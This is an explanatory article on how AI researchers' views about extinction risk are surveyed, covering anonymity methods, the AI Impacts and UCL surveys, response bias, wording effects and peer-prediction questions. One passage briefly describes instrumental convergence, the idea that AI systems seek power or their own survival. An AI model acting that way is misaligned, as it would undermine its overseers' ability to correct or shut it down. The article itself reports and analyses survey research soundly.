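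No published survey of researchers' views on AI risk appears to have used randomised response, a list experiment or the crosswise model. The large surveys ask directly. According to its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts took the 5% medians for extinction in its 2023 survey straight from respondents' answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with statements such as that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) came closer by putting indirectly worded questions to 214 university teachers to reduce cautious answers. But it asked about their use of AI rather than its dangers, and indirect wording does not hide an answer as the coin toss in randomised response does.

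Surveyors may avoid masked questions partly because they require many more respondents. AI risk surveys usually ask each person for a number, but the basic masked questions yield only the share of people above some threshold. Forced response, in which a die roll sometimes determines the answer a person gives, can handle numbers, but it too would require a much larger sample. Surveyors may also doubt that AI researchers lie on anonymous forms often enough to justify the effort. An easy way to find out would be to give a random half of the respondents in the next large survey a masked version of one question.

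### Proving employment without giving a name

Masking hides what a person believes, but the surveyor may still need to know who they are to confirm that they work at an AI company. A *ring signature* removes that need because it proves that a member of a listed group signed a message but doesn't reveal which member. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's *How to Leak a Secret* gives the example of a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a leak came from inside the cabinet.

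Each person in the group has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a number, and a secret key, which only they hold and which reverses the scrambling. The signer picks a random starting number and a random number for each colleague, then scrambles the colleagues' numbers with their public keys. A formula that depends on the message combines all the scrambled numbers in a chain, which must end at the starting number. Only one scrambled value in the signer's own place makes that happen. The signer calculates this value, unscrambles it with their secret key and publishes the full set of numbers with the message. A reader can scramble the numbers again and check that the chain ends where it started, which shows that somebody in the group used a secret key. But every member's number looks equally random, so in a group of 400, even someone with unlimited computing power has only a one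 in 400 chance of guessing the signer.

A ring signature can include colleagues without their agreement or knowledge, but they need public keys that outsiders can connect to them, and most employees have none. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the cryptocurrency Monero as the only real use of ring signatures so far. Its author has built signing software but does not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to adopt the keys it needs. One person could also use the basic scheme to answer a survey fifty times without detection. A poll would need linkable ring signatures, a variant that shows when two messages come from the same unknown signer.

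Company email accounts are a more practical starting point, because employees already have them. An app called StealthNote uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets others confirm a statement is true without learning anything else. In *StealthNote*, Lisa A. (2025) explains that the user signs in with a Google work account, and Google returns a digitally signed token containing the user's name, email address and a fingerprint of the message they want to post. The user's browser then produces a proof that Google signed a token with this fingerprint and an address at this company. The name and full address never leave the user's device, and any reader can check the proof. But the proof shows only that the writer has an account at the company, so a recruiter would count the same as a senior researcher.

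ASML, a laboratory at Harvard, has built similar tools with Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. In one, described in ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, the employee sends an email from work containing a unique code disguised as a grocery list. The signature that mail servers already attach to outgoing messages confirms that the email came from the company. Another tool, a browser extension, confirms that a LinkedIn profile lists a verified work address, without collecting the person's name.

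Few technology workers seem to use such tools. BitDegree's *StealthNote Uses Zero-Knowledge Proof to Let Employees Go Incognito* reports that StealthNote's early users came from cryptocurrency firms and universities, and mostly posted greetings and support for privacy tools. The Harvard tools are prototypes, though one has a public demonstration. Most workers who want to speak anonymously still have to trust whoever runs the service. The workplace review site Glassdoor promises to keep reviews anonymous, but it asks people for their names when they sign up for its discussion forum, as it explained in Fortune's *Glassdoor CEO* (2024). Organisers of open letters sometimes verify signers and withhold their names, as they did for a letter by Google and OpenAI staff, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

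### What still leaks

A cryptographic proof does not hide how a person writes or what they know. AI agents have already identified scientists from interview transcripts without names, and a long post about an internal safety test gives them similar material. Timing can also reduce the number of possible authors. If a message refers to a meeting that ended an hour earlier and only six people attended, its author is one of those six, even if the ring signature lists 400 people.

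Computer records may reveal more than the message does. The LessWrong post warns that the servers that pass on ring-signed messages can see who posts and who reads them. An employer may also be able to see which outside services its staff sign in to or email. A commenter on *Whistleblowing Twitter Bot*, also on LessWrong, asked whether OpenAI could check if a verification tool had contacted an employee's work address. The reply was that the employee could generate the proof offline from an email they already had, so no new message would pass through the company's system. This works because of the same mail-server signatures that Specter, Park and Green (2019) treat as a danger in *KeyForge*, since they also let a thief prove that stolen emails are genuine.

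A risk survey could avoid most of these leaks more easily than a whistleblower can. Respondents could choose a number from a short list and write no comments, and the surveyor could accept answers over several weeks and publish them all at once. A linkable signature would stop anyone from answering twice. The employer might still find out that someone took part, but if hundreds of colleagues did too, that would reveal little about any one person's answer.

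## What have anonymous surveys of AI researchers found?

AI researchers' best-known estimate of extinction risk is 5%, the median answer in an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts. A larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL) in the summer of 2024 found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two figures are compatible, although they may seem to conflict. The more serious doubts are about who replied and how much the wording influenced their answers.

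### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50, or an equivalent charity donation, for about 15 minutes' work. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had replied, a response rate of 15%. Newspapers covered the results in January 2024, but the journal version appeared only in October 2025, two years after the survey closed.

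The invitation promised to anonymise the results, but in practice the answers were confidential rather than anonymous. Each person received a private link, and the researchers later looked up the careers of 369 respondents to check whether they correlated with their answers, which required knowing who had said what. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in the AI Impacts FAQ that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. Respondents who feared their employer were probably well protected, though less protected if they hoped to work in AI safety and cared what Grace thought of them.

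All respondents answered a question about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent was randomly assigned one of three extinction questions. In the basic version, they estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

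| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic question, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. A journalist could fairly describe someone who gave both answers as hopeful about AI or as worried that it might end humanity.

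These answers may not reflect researchers' current opinions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Researchers can evidently expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but does not appear to have published them.

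### The UCL survey of 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers, chosen at random from a larger list, to take the unpaid survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. About 7,600 people started it between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The paper mentions a consent form and an ethics review, but no promise of anonymity.

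The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people typed a reply. The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team put worries about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values in a separate category, which had 4.0%. Together the two make 7.4%, or slightly less if some replies fell into both. But not everyone in the control category was thinking of extinction. One person worried about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests.

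The 5% from AI Impacts is the median probability that respondents gave to extinction, while the 3% from UCL is the share of respondents who named extinction as their greatest worry. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% and think it almost certain that people will use AI to spread false news. If 97 of them name false news as their greatest worry and three name extinction, a surveyor could report both a 5% median and a 3% share without contradiction. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have had similar priorities. When Grace and colleagues asked them about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

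Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL team got a response rate of only 4%, reported no attempt to reduce or measure bias in who replied, and excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires. The 4% counts only the responses the UCL team analysed. Counting everyone who started the survey gives 7.6%, still half the AI Impacts rate. Both teams also had views on the subject. The UCL team presents its 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and AI Impacts takes money from funders who consider those risks serious.

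### Who replied

About 85% of the people with working addresses did not answer the AI Impacts survey, and a modest difference between them and the respondents could change the median answer. On the question put to everyone, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It might still be 2% or 3%, which would not be reassuring, but the respondents' median of 5% is less certain than a sample of 2,778 suggests.

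AI Impacts has good evidence that the median extinction estimate of 5% did not result from worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median was also 5%.

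People who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%. They may have learned something that others had not, or they may have thought about it because it already frightened them. The paper's other figures on this contradict each other. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, but in another, the median for what appears to be the same group is 5%.

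People who dismiss the risk may have stayed away, which is harder to rule out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined to take part. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all 492 had answered below 5%, the share of people at or above 5% would have dropped from 58% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%.

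But that is an extreme assumption, because people abandon surveys for many reasons. They could also see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and extinction was first mentioned on the third. Of those who began answering, 95% finished. AI Impacts asked people who ignored its 2024 survey to explain why, and twelve did. Two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

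Grace and colleagues compared the 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. This gap matters most for a study of career pressure. The industry researchers who did reply gave the same median extinction estimate as academics, 5%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the employees with the most to lose may be the ones who did not reply. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. People who had taken their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia probably reduced the overall figure.

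Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she seldom answers requests for work from strangers. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. She was right that senior researchers reply less often, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But those who did respond held much the same views as other respondents, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field, the share was lower, at 48%. Mitchell also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have had other priorities.

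Grace and colleagues offered payment to attract people who had no particular interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues offered the money to everyone. Fifty dollars is worth less to someone on an AI company's salary than to a doctoral student, which may be one reason few industry researchers responded. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more and seeing whether the answers change.

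### Whether the sponsor mattered

Open Philanthropy helped fund the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American links this grant-maker to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Critics suspect that this influenced the questions. Respondents might also have recognised the organisation and told it what they thought it wanted to hear.

AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations, including those of Oxford University and MIRI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of people responded to each combination of logos. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The comparison also measured only response rates. To test whether logos changed people's answers, a surveyor would need to assign them at random and compare the risk estimates.

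In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences as AI Impacts a very similar question about long-run outcomes. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference could be due to the sponsor, the year or the people who chose to reply.

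Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also finds it odd to suspect her of spending about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introducing bias to please funders. Her replies address the charge of dishonesty better than the concern that funders influence which questions get asked. Funders who care about extinction will tend to pay for surveys that ask about it, whereas UCL's researchers, who had other interests, asked an open question.

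### Wording and answer format

Dietterich also objected that the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction.

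Dietterich's objection does not apply to all the results. The three extinction questions did not ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, yet they produced figures at least as high as the question that included this assumption. The mean answer to the basic extinction question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome in the question with the assumption. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, we would expect the question that included it to produce the higher figure. That question also required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the 9% figure.

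Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because naming a mechanism seems to matter. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the median was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control, and the same was true in 2022. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps a specific story made disaster easier to imagine. The time limit had less effect. The median was 5% both for the next 100 years and for all time, although fewer people gave at least 10% when there was a time limit.

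Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. People asked to name the year for a given probability also expected machines to master all tasks in about half the time expected by people asked to give the probability for a given year.

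The most extreme example comes from a 2023 forecasting study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the public with college degrees for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

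If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would reflect how people use percentages as much as what they think about AI. AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule probability. People who have thought a lot about AI have presumably come across other small probabilities, yet their estimates are no lower.

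These arguments work well against the idea that people had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up, but less well if people had no number in mind until they saw the answer box. A percentage scale may suggest that anything below 1% is negligible, while a list of freak accidents encourages people to give a tiny probability. In that case, neither answer reflects a belief people held before the survey. Grace and her colleagues could settle this by giving a random half of their next sample the lightning examples and the "1 in X" format.

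A later use of the basic extinction question shows how much the choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a slightly altered version, with ranges to choose from instead of a blank box. Even before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The ranges may have contributed, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. But people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be more worried than most, so their answers should not be taken as those of AI researchers.

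### Smaller and more recent surveys

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as power or their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some might change their minds after reading the arguments, and others may have ignored the subject because they had already judged it unimportant.

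In a *Delphi study*, experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before revising their own. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used this method with 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the experts saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. According to MIT Sloan, they judged catastrophic risks to be far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. The experts specialized in AI risk, so their answers do not represent AI researchers in general. Showing people the group's view can also change what they report, by making an unpopular opinion feel safer or by encouraging them to conform.

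The public data from a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, connected with the Summit on Existential Security, cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Anyone whose estimate would embarrass them or their employer had a reason to refuse, so the published estimates could be lower or higher than those of the full group, depending on which opinions people were reluctant to reveal.

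Opinion may have shifted further since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower, while 39% chose faster. This would be a large change of opinion, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option, and it told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about falling behind a competitor.

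### Comparing survey answers with public statements

None of these surveys compared respondents' private answers with their public statements, but they can still contradict a claim about the profession as a whole. AI Impacts points out that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the 2023 answers show that this was false. The answers don't show that researchers had been concealing their worry, since a reporter had probably never asked most of the 2,778 respondents about it.

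A researcher can also sound dismissive in public and concerned in a survey while being sincere both times. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Someone who believes that, and also puts the chance of extinction at 5%, might tell a journalist that the public misunderstands AI, and readers would conclude that the researcher sees no danger.

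Comparing academics with industry employees does not settle the matter either. The two groups' median estimates of extinction risk were equal in the AI Impacts survey, and Responsible AI UK found that similar shares of each named existential risk. This could mean that company staff were not hiding their fears on confidential forms, or that they were more worried than academics to begin with and hid the difference. UCL's company respondents did differ from academics on other subjects. More of them thought that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none named its environmental impact as their main worry, compared with 2% of people at universities and research organisations. Loyalty to employers or self-selection could explain these differences too.

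Some readers have tried to infer reticence from differences between surveys. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger's post about his 2021 survey, wondered whether people avoid giving high estimates that will be public and attributed to them, but conceded that this felt like an explanation invented after the fact.

Surveyors may already hold better evidence. The organisers of the February 2026 survey presumably still have the answers of people who refused to share them. If enough people refused, the organisers could publish the average of those answers without exposing anyone, and compare it with the average of the 59. AI Impacts could go further because it knows who its respondents are. With their consent, it could find those who have given a probability of extinction in an interview or on a podcast, subtract that number from their confidential answer to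 the same question, and publish only the average difference.

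## What is learned by asking researchers to predict their colleagues' answers?

A surveyor who doubts that researchers will describe their own fears can ask them about their colleagues instead. A *peer prediction question* asks a respondent what share of colleagues will give each answer. By comparing these guesses with the real answers, the surveyor can see how badly the group misjudges its own views. A guess may also hint at the respondent's own view, because someone who won't admit to being frightened may still guess that half their colleagues are.

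Suppose a surveyor anonymously asks 200 laboratory staff whether they put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%, and then asks them to guess what share of the others will say yes. 40% say yes, but the average guess is 20%. Staff think the view is half as common as it is, and a worried employee who believes that four in five colleagues disagree has a reason to keep quiet. Such an underestimate is characteristic of pluralistic ignorance, although the strict definition also requires that a majority hold the view, as they would if 60% said yes and the average guess was 30%.

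Psychologists have long made such comparisons. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a classic example, in which Prentice and Miller (1993) asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. According to this summary, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed the average student was, whichever question came first.

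What a gap means depends on whether people answered sincerely about themselves. Suppose the laboratory's figures were the other way round, with 20% saying yes and an average guess of 40%. Staff might be overestimating how worried their colleagues are. Or the average guess might be right, with 40% holding the view and half of them hiding it even on an anonymous form. The surveyor can't tell which from the two percentages alone. If a masked question, such as a list experiment, also put the share at 20%, hidden worry would be a less likely explanation.

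### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) is the fullest comparison of AI researchers' views with their guesses about one another's. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of 32 statements. They had no neutral option, but they could call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

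Michael and colleagues defined an active researcher as anyone who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part. The team advertised on Twitter and mailing lists, handed out stickers at a conference, and wrote personally to 568 prolific authors. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with about 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

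The later conference version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) gives these figures for some of the statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work, but survey respondents used their own definitions.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
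| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
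| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will probably inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42% |

In 2022, about a third of the NLP researchers surveyed thought an AI catastrophe was plausible, and the average guess of that share was within one percentage point. This is evidence against the idea that researchers were hiding their worry from one another, though they could still have been hiding it from reporters.

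Individual guesses were much worse than the average, typically missing by around 20 points across the whole survey. Michael and colleagues found that people who called themselves completely confident in their guesses had an average error of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. Many researchers therefore probably had a poor idea of how many colleagues worried about catastrophe, with guesses that were too high offsetting those that were too low in the average.

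Uncertain people may also choose the middle range, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. Michael and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why respondents expected more controversy than there was. It could account for part of the largest gap in the survey, the 30 points on scaling, and part of the 29-point gap on whether linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a leading system. But it can't explain why the average guess on the second question was below 50% when most respondents agreed, so that is a clearer case of pluralistic ignorance. In another such case, two-thirds agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was 48%. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be reluctant to say so in public.

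Some of the apparent misjudgment comes from who took part. Respondents guessed about the whole field, but the survey could compare their guesses only with the answers of a mostly academic sample. Among academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. If the field has a larger share of industry researchers than the sample, a correct guess would have looked too low. This can't explain every gap, because even among industry respondents, 68% wanted NLP to draw more on neighbouring sciences, well above the average guess of 53%.

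The catastrophe question also meant different things to different people. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results, reports that some comments described weapons launched because a system failed in unfamiliar conditions, a very different scenario from AI taking control. Other respondents told the team they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues regard the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to side with the camp they associate with it. They argue that such problems affect the guesses as much as the answers, so comparing the two is still meaningful. But the comparison would then be between how people take sides and how others expect them to, and neither figure need match what people sincerely think.

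### Later surveys of AI researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through internet forum posts. Respondents rated how much they agreed with various claims and how much they thought the alignment community agreed (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also thought their colleagues saw research on making AI more capable as incompatible with research on making it safe, when most did not. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

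AE Studio's format can show the direction of a misjudgment but not its size. If 60% of researchers reject a claim and everyone knows it, all of them should answer that the community rejects it. Their ratings of the community would then be far more lopsided than their own views, although nobody had made a mistake. On the arrival of AGI, however, the two leaned in opposite directions, which could not happen if researchers knew their colleagues' views perfectly.

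AE Studio put similar questions to about 250 people active in effective altruism. Respondents rated how promising it is to work on AI risk on a five-point scale, and they expected the community to average 4.43, but the actual average was 3.84. Someone in the movement who is lukewarm about AI risk may therefore feel more unusual than they are and be slower to say what they think.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, used a format better suited to probabilities. They asked 67 experts how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what median answer experts in their own field would give. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Seven professional forecasters erred in the other direction, guessing 30% when their median was 15%. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or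 professional pressure may keep people from voicing high estimates, which then seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that experts who consider such computers likely may have been more willing to take part, and that respondents did not allow for this.

Neither survey asked people to guess their colleagues' estimates of extinction risk, and no survey of AI researchers appears to have done so. AI Impacts could easily add this question to its next survey by asking respondents for their own estimate and then for the median answer they expect from other researchers.

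### Whether correcting a misjudgment changes behaviour

If people keep quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think, telling them what their colleagues think should make some of them act differently. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and a typical participant knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered rewards for guessing how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

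The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who were told the number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of the others. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who were told the number had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to establish whether more of them had found work.

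Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether the men's stated support was sincere. In a separate national survey, 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly, and a list experiment put agreement at 80%. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged their views only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. AI researchers who rarely discuss risk with their colleagues may likewise misjudge their colleagues' views more than those who discuss it often.

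Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the subject. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students in Riyadh that found much the same underestimate of support for women working, but markedly different patterns for questions about the effects on family life. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, cite a global survey in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43% were. They describe the evidence on correcting such errors as mixed, with the best results when the errors are large.

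A correction may also lead people to act against their own views. Of the men in Riyadh, 65 had said that women should not be allowed to work outside the home. The correction seemed to raise sign-ups for the app by about 11 points in this group too, although the group was too small to rule out chance. The correction might have changed these men's minds, or they might have gone along with a majority they had not known about. If more AI researchers signed a public warning after learning that most of their colleagues were worried, some of the new signatures could also be conformity.

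Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI researchers. A laboratory could tell a random half of its staff what share of their colleagues put the risk above 10%, and then see who agrees to speak at a public meeting. In 2022, NLP researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views on catastrophe were right on average, but individual guesses were often wrong. If the same were true at the laboratory, the correction might make some people more willing to speak and others less willing.

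### The surprisingly popular answer

Guesses about other people's answers can also help settle questions of fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that turns out more common than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* one. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Since both groups predict many yes answers, the share of people who say no is higher than the average prediction, which makes the correct answer the surprisingly popular one.

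The method works because people's predictions allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Suppose also that everyone knows these two percentages and at first considers both possibilities equally likely. Someone inclined to say yes treats that inclination as evidence that Philadelphia is the capital, raises the probability to 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no lowers the probability to 20% and predicts that 66% will say yes.

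| | Share who say yes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 60% | 73% | No |
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 77% | Yes |

A majority says yes in both cases, so a vote can't distinguish them. But every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, so the true answer is always more common than predicted. As Prelec explained in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, some evidence is widely known, while other evidence is known only to small groups. A majority vote counts the widely known evidence once for every person who has it.

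Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including questions about state capitals and general knowledge, images of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and artworks that professionals and laypeople priced. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors than majority voting, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the rule could seldom overturn the majority.

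The rule is a poor guide to what people sincerely think. Most people who say that Philadelphia is the capital mean it, yet their answer is rejected under the rule. Seung himself called the method "elitist", according to PsyPost, because it is meant to identify people with expert knowledge. In the laboratory where 40% put the risk above 10% and the average guess of that share is 20%, the rule would select "above 10%" as the answer, although 60% of the staff sincerely disagree.

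That conclusion might also be wrong. The rule assumes that people underestimate how common a view is because its supporters have evidence that others lack. But worried staff may have kept quiet out of fear, in which case their colleagues would underestimate how common the worry is, whether or not the worried staff had better evidence. The rule also can't make up for evidence that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues recommend asking what is more likely given current evidence, and the evidence about extinction from AI may be misleading or incomplete.

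People can manipulate the rule too. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that hardly anyone will say yes, so that the actual support for "yes" looks more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards accurate predictions as well as surprisingly common answers.

### Where the guesses come from

People tend to overestimate how many others share their view. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) calls this the false consensus effect, and psychologists also call it *projection*. Suppose that 80 of the 200 people in the laboratory put the risk above 10%. On average, they guess that 32% of staff hold that view, while the other 120 guess 12%, so the overall average is 20%. Projection probably explains the difference between the two groups, but not why both guess below the true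 figure of 40%. The climate surveys showed a similar mixture, which Powdthavee and Geiger describe as projection with a systematic downward bias.

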